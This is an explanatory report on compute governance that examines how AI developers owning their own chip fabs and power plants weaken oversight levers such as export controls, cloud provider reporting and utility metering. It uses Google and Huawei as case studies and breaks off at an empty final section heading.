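# Compute governance when an AI developer owns its own chip factories and power plants

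## Which oversight levers depend on the developer's suppliers

Compute governance is the oversight of AI through the computing power it runs on. Specialists call this power compute and measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or chips. Developers train the leading AI models on tens of thousands of specialised processors at once, so a government that knows who has these processors, or can decide who gets them, has some influence over who builds the models. Export controls on AI chips are the best-known example.

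Most proposals of this kind work through the companies that make the developer's chips, rent it data centres and sell it electricity. Developers have begun to do some of this themselves, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, and SpaceX and Tesla plan to make their own AI chips in a project called Terafab. No developer owns every stage of its supply chain today, but each stage a developer takes over removes an outside company that a government could have questioned or instructed.

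*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) set out what became the standard case for governing compute. It starts by contrasting chips with data, algorithms and trained models. Those are information, and anyone who gets a copy can make another, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one party can use at a time. Large clusters of chips are also easy to detect. By the paper's calculation, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before networking and cooling, and they sit in industrial buildings that need permits and a power allocation. Anyone with access can count the chips and look up how fast each one works. Whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them, in the last resort by unplugging them. The chips also come from very few suppliers.

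Some of these properties are lost when the developer owns its supply chain. A data centre gives off the same heat whoever made its chips, and an inspector inside can count them just as well. But the power to withhold chips belongs to whoever possesses them. Sastry and colleagues point out that a would-be user either holds the chips or, more commonly, rents them from a cloud company that does. When the developer holds the chips, only the party under oversight can cut off access to them. The small number of suppliers also stops mattering at any stage where the developer supplies itself.

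An inspector could also count more than anyone now does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the compute rules of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on figures reported by developers themselves and had no independent technical way to check them.

### Who holds each stage

The supply chain for AI chips begins with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The newest chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD's competition committee, traces the rest of the chain.

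The machines go into fabs, the factories that make chips on the wafers. TSMC of Taiwan has about 90% of the contract manufacturing business for the most advanced chips, and in 2024 its leadership said 99% of the world's AI accelerators were made with its technology. Samsung and Intel are its nearest rivals. Most companies that design AI chips own no fabs. Nvidia, which has over 80% of the market for AI graphics processors, pays others to make its chips, as do Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for the chips they design for their own use. All of them need specialised design software, which comes mainly from three firms.

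AI processors need high-bandwidth memory beside them, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate its supply. Specialists such as ASE and Amkor used to handle packaging, which involves cutting, mounting and enclosing the finished chips, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel increasingly do it themselves for advanced chips.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have over 60% of the world cloud market, and smaller companies such as CoreWeave rent out computing only for AI. Their data centres get electricity from utilities that may be local monopolies. The three large cloud companies have also bought stakes in energy suppliers or signed long-term contracts with them, and some of these deals involve restarting nuclear plants.

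A stage of the supply chain is a chokepoint if it has so few independent firms that controlling them amounts to controlling their customers. Lithography and advanced fabrication are clearly chokepoints. Electricity is one only locally, because a developer that cannot get a grid connection can buy turbines.

### Sorting the levers

A lever is any means by which an overseer learns about, refuses or stops a use of compute. Levers differ in what they do. Sales records let an overseer learn about a use, a licence requirement lets it refuse one, and a utility can stop work already under way by cutting the power. Levers also differ in who operates them, and in whether that party would still be independent if the developer owned that stage of the supply chain.

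| Lever | What it does | Who operates it | If the developer owns the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Refuse; licence applications also inform | The exporting state, through chip makers and sellers | Nothing to license if the developer makes its chips and keeps them in the same country |
| Controls on chipmaking tools | Refuse | States where the toolmakers operate | Still works, and matters more, since a developer with a fab has to buy tools |
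| Chip sales records | Inform | Chip designers, fabs and resellers | Production logs replace invoices, and the developer writes the logs |
| Cloud customer checks | Inform, refuse and stop | The cloud provider | The developer checks itself |
| Security features in chips | Inform; some proposed designs could stop | The chip designer, or whoever holds the keys | The developer designs its own monitor |
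| Utility metering and connection | Inform, refuse and stop | The utility or grid operator | Partial if the site keeps a grid connection, gone if it has none |
| Environmental permits | Inform, refuse and stop | A public agency | Still works; a fab or a power plant needs permits of its own |
| Legal duties on the developer | Inform; regulators and courts can also stop | The state with jurisdiction | Still works, but starts from the developer's own statement |

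Checks that rely on cloud companies lose the most when a developer supplies its own compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies secure AI systems, record who uses how much compute, verify what customers tell regulators and cut off customers who break the rules. It would extend these duties to developers that run their own data centres, so that a company could not escape them by classing its usage as internal. That closes the legal gap, but the developer would still be keeping records on itself, with no second party involved.

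Features inside the chip have a similar problem, and they are also unfinished. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Ansari considers them weak against anyone determined to cheat, because engineers built them for debugging and software can reach them. Purpose-built meters do not exist yet. The legislation nearest to passing, the Chip Security Act, has the narrower aim of preventing smuggling. Congress may attach it to this year's defence bill. The March 2026 text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), covers chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". The Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including site audits and signals that reveal a chip's location. The technology's readiness is disputed. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking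 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia representatives told a sponsor of the bill that they could track chips, while Nvidia's industry association called the requirements potentially infeasible. Either way, the quoted requirement would not cover chips that an American developer made and kept in the United States.

The electricity lever exists for reasons unrelated to AI safety. American grid operators worry about shortages and about who pays for new power plants, and they learn about data centres as a by-product, which could be useful for oversight. In October 2026 the US Energy Department urged PJM, a regional grid operator, to track continuously whether large projects enter service, shrink or disappear (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Refusing power to data centres is harder than collecting information about them.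 PJM had also proposed to cut supply to large consumers that brought no matching new generation, but the federal energy regulator rejected most of that plan on the grounds that it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A rule like PJM's would reward developers for bringing their own generation. The operator could still monitor the power from a new plant that feeds the grid, but not from one on the developer's own site with no grid connection.

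### Dependence moves upstream

The table might suggest that a developer escapes one lever for each stage it buys. Usually it swaps one supplier for another further back.

If a developer rents all its compute, its cloud provider knows roughly what sort of job it is running, on how many chips and for how long, and can end the job immediately. If the developer instead buys chips and builds its own data centre, the chip seller knows how many chips it shipped but not how they are used. The seller can refuse further orders but cannot recall chips it has already sold. A developer that designs its own chips, as Google does, still needs a fab such as TSMC, which knows how many wafers it processed. A developer with its own fab still needs machines from ASML, design software and, unless it makes its own, memory. ASML in turn depends on optical parts from a subsidiary of the German firm Carl Zeiss, and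 owns 24.9% of that subsidiary.

A developer that owns its chip factories and power plants still depends on suppliers, but this dependence gives overseers a weaker lever. A toolmaker's records show how many machines it sold. To work out how many chips those machines produced, an overseer has to estimate how many hours they ran and what share of the chips on each wafer worked. The lever also takes longer to have an effect. Refusing to sell lithography machines limits the chips a developer can make some years from now but does little about the ones it already has. Power is a partial exception. A developer with its own gas turbines no longer depends on the utility, but it does depend on a turbine maker and, in most cases, on a pipeline that someone can close at once.

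It is unclear how long the upstream chokepoints will last. Jackson and Hogg describe the organisation of many layers as relatively stable, and the barriers they list are formidable, including tools that cost hundreds of millions of dollars each and fabs that take years to build. But they also report that vertical integration is increasing in an industry where historically no one company could produce everything. Ansari is more worried, and argues that the period in which a few manufacturers could put oversight features into nearly all AI chips is already ending. He cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. A developer that starts planning a fab today could plausibly have it running before then.

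### A government at home and a state abroad

When a developer no longer relies on outside suppliers, some overseers lose far more than others. A government can still compel a company on its own soil to hand over records on pain of a fine, send inspectors, deny a building permit or ask a court to shut a site, whoever made the chips inside. It keeps that authority but loses a convenient intermediary and an independent source of information. It also needs a law in force. The United States required large developers and cloud companies to report under a 2023 executive order, until a new order revoked it in January 2025.

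A foreign state cannot read the meter, refuse the permit or fine the company, which rules out the last three rows of the table unless the two states have an agreement. It can only refuse to supply the company, at a chokepoint that it or an ally controls.

The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 shows how much this oversight depends on intermediaries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls, presented it as a way to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on chip shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains how it works. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing significant compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. This requirement depends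 on what the seller knows about its customer. The rule also tightens a duty on fabs and packaging firms. When an advanced processor comes from a designer without the right approval, they must presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip, and the rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise. A foreign designer avoids this obstacle if it has its own fab beyond the reach of American law, which leaves Washington with controls on the fab's equipment.

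The same rule is much more lenient for American companies. It adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, then exempts qualifying buyers with US headquarters as long as the exporter files a report. A developer that shipped home-made chips to its own site in Malaysia would presumably be the exporter and so would be reporting on itself. Malaysia, however, would have all the powers of a home government over the site, because the data centre would be on its soil.

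### Correctness and completeness

Without outside parties, oversight starts from the developer's own declaration of its sites, chips or computing work. The verifier (a regulator, inspectorate or other state) must check whether the declaration is true and whether it leaves anything out. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls these correctness and completeness in its safeguards, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

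*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work for AI in the same way. A verifier must confirm that the developer described its declared uses of large-scale compute accurately and that those uses complied with the rules. It must also rule out undeclared uses, which could take place in a known data centre, in a hidden one, or on a large stock of chips scattered over many places.

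Self-supply mainly makes it harder for inspectors to check that a developer has declared all its chips. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips at two sites, and inspectors count 100,000 there. The declaration is correct for those sites, but the chip maker's invoices show that it delivered 130,000, so the inspectors know to ask about the other 30,000. If the developer had made the chips in its own fab, the production figure would also have come from the developer. The inspectors could still have counted the chips at the two sites, but they would have had no reason to look elsewhere.

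Some of the methods that Baker and colleagues examine do not depend on suppliers. Network taps and power sensors can sit alongside chips of any make if the developer lets the verifier install them, but they provide no information about buildings the verifier doesn't know exist. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence could expose such buildings. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three unclear. They say that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on how well those people lie. A developer with its own fab and power plant needs about as many people to run them as its suppliers did, but those people all work for the same employer.

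## US oversight through cloud providers, and the developers it could not reach

The United States came closest to overseeing AI through cloud companies in 2023 and 2024, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI and the Commerce Department began turning it into rules. The department sent out one mandatory survey, but the rules it drafted never took effect. Their wording still shows which developers this kind of oversight reaches and which it misses.

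### What a cloud provider can see

Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to act as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers for the regulator, and compare them to banks. A bank checks who its customers are, keeps records of their transactions, reports suspicious ones and can freeze an account. Far fewer companies can host the training of a leading AI model than can take deposits, so the regulator would deal with fewer intermediaries.

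Cloud providers keep names, addresses and payment details that help identify a customer, but a determined customer can fake much of this. Billing records are far harder to falsify, and they show what hardware the customer reserved and for how many hours. Providers also track power use and the traffic between machines to keep their equipment running well, and some track how busy each chip is. Customers could disguise their work from this monitoring, but doing so would probably slow the work down.

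Billing records alone let a cloud provider estimate the most computation a customer could have performed. For example, a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second has roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the numerical precision of the operations. In 60 days at 34% of its theoretical speed, the utilisation that Heim and colleagues assume in a similar calculation, it performs about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If the customer had told a regulator that it trained nothing above 10²⁶ operations, the provider would know that the customer had enough computing power to exceed that figure.

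The provider would not yet know whether the customer had trained a large model, because the same chips could have been used to train several small ones or to answer users' questions. Large training runs do have a recognisable pattern, in which tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular ways, with little traffic to the internet. One classifier that Heim and colleagues cite, built on data from an MIT computing cluster, distinguished AI jobs across ten types of model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that it would be as accurate in real data centres, because researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator.

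Providers normally do not see their customers' code or training data, so they cannot tell what a model is learning from or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. They can close an account, but they cannot yet block one forbidden model without interrupting the customer's other work. A developer could also split a training run among several providers so that none of them sees a reportable total. To catch this, Heim and colleagues propose that providers estimate how fast a customer is computing as well as how much it has computed.

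### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, gave cloud companies a much smaller role. Section 4.2 placed duties on developers and on owners of computing clusters, and directed the Commerce Department to propose duties for cloud companies (Federal Register, 2023).

Developers of powerful general-purpose models had to tell the government about their training plans and who held the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. They also had to describe their security measures and share the results of red-team tests, which look for dangerous abilities and flaws. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

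Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if it had a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second within one data centre and network links of over 100 gigabits per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity would reach the training threshold in about 12 days at full theoretical speed, or 34 days at 34% utilisation.

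Under the cloud clause, American cloud companies would have to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to check their customers' identities and send the same reports through the American provider.

This clause did not cover an American developer renting from an American cloud company, partly because of the statutes Biden used. The duties on cloud companies rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which deals with threats from abroad. Those on developers and cluster owners rested on the Defense Production Act, which concerns the industrial capacity behind national defence.

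If OpenAI trained a model in a Microsoft data centre, OpenAI had to report the training run and Microsoft had to report the cluster, but Microsoft did not have to say what OpenAI did there. The government could still compare the two reports. If OpenAI described a run too large for any cluster on record, officials would know that one of the companies had left something out. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to identify American developers of frontier AI too, so that the government could check the developers' reports against the provider's records.

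None of these reporting duties gave anyone the power to refuse or stop a training run by an American company.

### Two proposed rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drafted one rule for cloud customers and another for developers and cluster owners. The cloud rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024), also carried out a January 2021 order on foreign hackers' use of American servers, so its identity checks covered all foreign cloud customers, not only those training AI.

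Each American provider would have had to set up a customer identification programme and collect every customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. It would have had to verify the identities only of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner was someone who held at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. BIS asked commenters whether the information would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones, which would be difficult if a foreign customer lied.

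A report on a foreign training run would have contained these same contact and payment details, plus facts about the run such as its estimated number of operations and its start and completion dates. A provider would have broken the rule if it knew, or should have known, about such a run and failed to report it. The rule exempted foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, after commenters argued that covering them would go beyond the 2021 order.

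BIS published the draft rule for developers and cluster owners in the Federal Register (2024) that September. Companies would have notified BIS every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any new cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, including those they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. The draft raised the networking threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines sit in one data centre, so machines spread over several buildings could have counted as one cluster.

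The draft was weaker on clusters than the order it was based on. It required BIS to ask about training, weights, security and test results, but not about a cluster's location or capacity, though BIS could have added such questions. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded either threshold. It had already questioned some of them in January 2024, through a mandatory survey of companies it believed were developing or planning large models.

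### After the revocation

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before BIS had finalised either rule. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order, so the identity checks kept a legal basis. However, FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a page in a database of federal rules, lists no final version of the rule proposing them.

US policymakers have since returned to the problem of foreign customers. The November 2026 export rule on remote access works through the licences that chip exporters need, so it targets data centres abroad. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, describes a bill that applies to cloud companies themselves, the Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse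 by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, whereas the 2024 proposal would have made reports of large foreign training runs compulsory.

Bills in Congress would oversee American developers through auditors instead of cloud companies. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2026, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). As of mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed committee, including one covering outside audits and incident reports, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making developers disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose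 how they use AI*, 2026). For now, the American duties in force on developers themselves come from state laws.

### Google under each clause

Google is a good test of the 2023 order because it is a developer, a cloud company and a chip designer. It trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs, in data centres that it owns. It has no fab, so other companies make the chips. It buys electricity from utilities and power producers, and in 2025 it signed a contract for the output of an Iowa nuclear plant that the owner plans to restart. It is also moving into power generation. In December 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, agreed to buy Intersect, which develops power plants alongside data centres.

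| Duty in the order or the 2024 proposals | Did it cover Google? | Who outside Google could check? |
|---|---|---|
| Report training runs above 10²⁶ operations | Yes, as a developer | Nobody who operates the machines |
| Report large clusters, with location and capacity | Yes, as an owner | Chip suppliers and utilities in part, though the order gave them no role |
| Report large training runs by foreign customers | Yes, for outside customers | Google is the outside party |
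| Verify foreign customers' identities | Yes, for outside customers | Google is the outside party |

Using its own chips exempted Google from very little on paper, because the thresholds count operations and a TPU mattered as much as an Nvidia chip of the same speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who holds the world's AI chips, rates a seventh-generation TPU at about 2.3 H100s, so around 22,000 of them would reach the cluster threshold, counting 8-bit operations. Google publishes the speed of its own chips, but customers who rent TPUs can check this by timing them. If Google kept a chip only for internal use, a regulator would have to test it or rely on Google's figure.

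The cloud clause left out Google's own research. The January 2024 proposal defined a cloud service as something "offered to a consumer", who "contracts with a third party" for access to the hardware. That describes Anthropic renting TPUs from Google, but hardly Google DeepMind using them. DeepMind is headquartered in London, so if its British company had counted as a foreign customer, Google might have had to report its own laboratory to the Commerce Department. The wording about a third party suggests that BIS did not intend this, and the report would have come from Google anyway.

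The lack of a third party matters most for training runs. The government would have had statements from OpenAI and Microsoft about an OpenAI training run, whereas Google would have described both its training run and the cluster. Cluster capacity would also have been a poor guide to what Google trained, because the company divides its compute among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. Epoch AI considers it quite unclear which of these uses is largest at the big cloud companies.

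The cluster reports were easier to check from outside, because Google still buys its chips. Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs largely from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them to Google. An official with access to Broadcom's delivery records could count them much more accurately and could notice if Google's reported clusters accounted for too few chips, but would lose this check if Google made the chips in its own fab.

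The order's reporting clauses did not cover electricity, so generating its own power would not have changed Google's duties. It could, however, have removed some evidence of a large cluster. At about 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, a cluster at the threshold would draw 50 to 100 megawatts, which a utility would notice unless the site ran entirely on Google's own plant.

### When the provider is also the developer

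If Congress adopted Heim and colleagues' recommendation on American developers, it would affect some companies greatly but Google very little. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic owned hardly any of the compute they used, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. These providers would have been able to contradict the developers renting from them.

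Google must have internal records of who uses its chips, since it has to allocate them. A cloud bill is reliable partly because the provider loses money if it records too few hours and the customer will object if it records too many. DeepMind and Google's cloud division may compete for chips, which probably keeps the internal records fairly accurate from day to day. But both answer to the same management, and if management wanted to hide a training run, neither would have a reason to correct the records.

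The conflict of interest is greater for enforcement. A cloud company that suspends a customer loses revenue, but to enforce a rule against itself, Google would have to halt its own flagship product. Under a rule that relied on providers, Google would also police Anthropic, a direct competitor, and could learn when Anthropic began a large training run and how many chips it used. No company would have similar information about Google or power over it.

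Renting compute does not guarantee independent oversight either. Heim and colleagues point to the close partnerships between leading developers and their cloud providers, such as the one between OpenAI and Microsoft. A provider with a few enormous customers may be reluctant to report one of them. But the provider has its own lawyers and legal liabilities, and if it failed to report a customer, it would be taking a risk for another company's benefit.

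Even if the same rules covered internal use, Google would be supplying the evidence, so someone else would have to check it. In its January 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked whether cloud companies should have to undergo third-party or internal audits of their customer checks. An outside audit of compute records would be a better way to oversee Google than customer checks, provided the auditor could see the logs for all of Google's chips, not only those it had assigned to a declared training run.

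Government inspectors could also do the cloud provider's job. The Defense Production Act, as BIS quoted it in the Federal Register, allowed the president to inspect a company's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" and to take sworn testimony, but BIS planned only to send written questions. With no more than 15 companies to cover, visits would have been feasible if BIS could hire people who understood the machines. Banks are a useful comparison, since governments rely on them to report on customers but send examiners to check the banks themselves.

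A more technical remedy would use processors such as the H100, which have a protected area that can produce a signed statement about a computation without exposing the code or data. Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer could use such statements to prove to a regulator that it ran a certain safety test or left a certain dataset out of training, though they add that nobody has fully validated the method in commercial use. Neither the developer nor the cloud company designed the chip when the developer rents Nvidia hardware, but Google would have designed the TPU that signs statements about Google's own work, so the regulator would need an independent examination of the chip before relying on the signature.

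## Huawei: building a chip supply under export controls

Google owns its data centres but relies on other companies to make its chips. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, has had to build its own chip supply because American export controls have cut it off from one supplier after another since 2019. It designs Ascend AI processors, trains its own Pangu models and rents out computing through Huawei Cloud. The US government has no authority over Huawei's sites in China, so it can only act through suppliers.

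### What Huawei owns and what it buys

Huawei owns its chip designs and its cloud business, but who owns the fabs is less clear. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that Huawei still outsourced all its high-volume production to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. New fabs dedicated to Huawei could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines once fully running, according to *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

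Officially, these fabs belong to other companies. In 2025 the trade publication DIGITIMES relayed South Korean reports that Huawei controlled, directly or indirectly, seven chip firms with 11 fabs. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates a group of fabs partly funded by SiCarrier, a toolmaker Huawei created. The US government has been more cautious in public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) named SiCarrier, the memory maker SwaySure and several others as posing a "significant risk of contributing to the efforts of Huawei", which a company could do without belonging to Huawei. Huawei has rejected reports that it runs a network of state-backed fabs.

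Its memory supply is similarly uncertain. Huawei is reportedly working with SwaySure and the Chinese government on a memory fab in Shenzhen (Li, 2026, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*). it-daily's *China's Memory Manufacturing Push* gives a planned capacity of 140,000 wafers a month but notes that nobody has independently confirmed the project. Huawei also advertises "in-house" high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but it developed this with CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and relies on CXMT to produce memory in volume.

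In 2026, Huawei owns its chip designs and may own some fabs. It may also be planning a memory plant, but it still buys most of its processors and memory from other Chinese firms. The Chinese government can check Huawei's chip records against SMIC's wafer records only while SMIC makes the chips.

### Four kinds of control

American companies have needed a licence to sell to Huawei since 2019, and in October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all of China. The 2022 restrictions hurt Huawei's customers more than Huawei, which could sell them its own Ascend chips in place of the Nvidia chips they could no longer get. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that its business in China has "dropped to zero". The United States now licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200, but Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters in July 2026 that very few had shipped.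 Ascends have been an imperfect replacement. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek could not complete a training run on them even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

In 2020, the United States barred foreign foundries, the fabs that make chips for other companies, from using American technology to make Huawei's chips. This cut Huawei off from TSMC. SMIC took over with an older process and lower yields, but TSMC-made dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, still reached Huawei through intermediaries. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million of these Ascend dies, and Epoch AI values the wafers they were cut from at roughly $500 million.

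In response, a January 2025 rule made foundries presume that an advanced chip needed an export licence unless they had done certain checks. In a Senate Banking Committee (2026) letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the rule had become ineffective because the Trump administration had stopped enforcing the worldwide licence requirement it relied on. The new licence requirements in the November 2026 rule on remote access should close at least part of the gap.

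Controls on chipmaking tools also date from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) added 24 types of equipment and extended American jurisdiction over some tools made abroad. These rules and Dutch restrictions keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. SMIC instead prints fine patterns by passing wafers repeatedly through older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to, and Epoch AI expects the gap to stay that large until at least 2030.

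Huawei and SMIC have made up for some of the missing tools with stockpiles, older machines they can still buy legally, and Chinese copies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei has bought over $9 billion worth of tools, some for its own fabs and some to take apart and imitate.

The United States announced restrictions on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Samsung alone sent China seven million stacks between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues, who estimate that China obtained 13 million foreign stacks in all. As this stock runs down, CXMT is supplying some HBM, and Huawei has designed one chip, the Ascend 950PR, to work without HBM. The 950PR probably uses a cheaper, slower memory, which gives it half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025. Huawei is saving its scarce HBM for a sister chip, the 950DT.

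### Estimating output without sales records

Analysts who lack Huawei's sales records estimate its chip production from its inputs. Every finished chip needs both processor dies and memory, so whichever runs out first limits production.

The supply of dies depends on how many wafers the fab processes, how many dies fit on each wafer and what share of them work. A 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and about 80 such dies fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the defect density at which 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. By the same calculation, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work, and a wafer would supply seven chips. The newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, of which 35% would work, so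 a wafer would supply about 25 chips. An analyst who knew exactly how many wafers SMIC had processed for Huawei, but not which chip they were for, could still misjudge the number of chips by a factor of three.

Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. With the yields in this example, a tenth of that capacity would make about 500,000 910Cs or 1.8 million 950s in a year, before packaging losses. Phone chips and rival AI chips compete for the same wafers, but even a modest share would make many chips, so Patel and colleagues consider memory the bottleneck.

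A 910C uses eight stacks of HBM, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips. To estimate what was left for 2026, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks. It then subtracts the memory in Huawei's chips from late 2024 and 2025, allows for packaging failures, and finds that enough remained for another 280,000 910Cs. This estimate depends heavily on Huawei's assumed share, and falls to 150,000 if the share is 70%.

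Teardowns, in which engineers open a chip to identify its parts, help analysts decide which stockpiles of parts to subtract from. One teardown found that the 910C, which Huawei sold as its own chip, contained foreign parts, including TSMC dies and South Korean memory.

That helps explain why estimates for 2025 differ so widely. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000, and Epoch AI 800,000. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) describes the official figure as what Huawei could manufacture "indigenously", whereas the higher estimates include chips with TSMC dies. Those 2.9 million dies would have been enough for every Ascend that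 Patel and colleagues count in 2024 and 2025, so the number of finished chips is a poor guide to SMIC's production.

However, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC alone to make enough dies for a million 910Cs in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the official figure of 200,000 unless that figure also left out chips with foreign memory.

Bloomberg's sources described Huawei's production plans for 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports a target of about 600,000 910Cs, roughly double the 2025 output. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives a figure of up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line, including dies already in stock. Each 910C contains two dies, so these would be enough for at most 800,000 910Cs if Huawei made no other Ascend chips.

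| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Up to 200,000 | None given | Production capacity, apparently within China |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | Finished chips; the 2026 figure assumes only Chinese HBM |
| Bloomberg's sources | About 300,000 | About 600,000 | Planned output of the 910C only |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Finished chips with memory from all sources |

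Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is five or six times that of Patel and colleagues, but they nearly agree on how many chips Chinese HBM will supply, which Epoch AI puts at about 240,000. Epoch AI's estimate also includes 750,000 950PRs with slower memory, 430,000 910Cs with foreign HBM from earlier years, and 80,000 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM. Huawei later planned half its output around slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models.

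The outside estimate's total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship. But this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because half of the estimate, the 750,000 950PRs, also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

Two timing assumptions cut Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. Epoch AI assumes that memory wafers take five months to become finished chips, and that CXMT reaches the capacity forecast for each year only at the end of that year.

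The figures are precise enough to compare Huawei with Nvidia but too rough to check a declaration. Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, and even the extremes of its range put Huawei at no more than 6%. But if Huawei's true share were 6%, it would have about 500,000 more H100-equivalents than the central estimate, enough for at least five clusters at the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Inspectors could narrow that range considerably by counting wafers inside the fabs.

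Outside estimates of Huawei's chip supply will probably become less reliable as the company buys less abroad. Analysts could count Samsung's memory shipments, and Epoch AI inferred later smuggling from unusual jumps in two distributors' published revenue. Chinese suppliers leave fewer records abroad, although CXMT's stock market listing in July 2026 should bring some disclosure. Foreign toolmakers' financial accounts will still help, but only to estimate what Huawei's suppliers could make.

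### Whether the controls still bind

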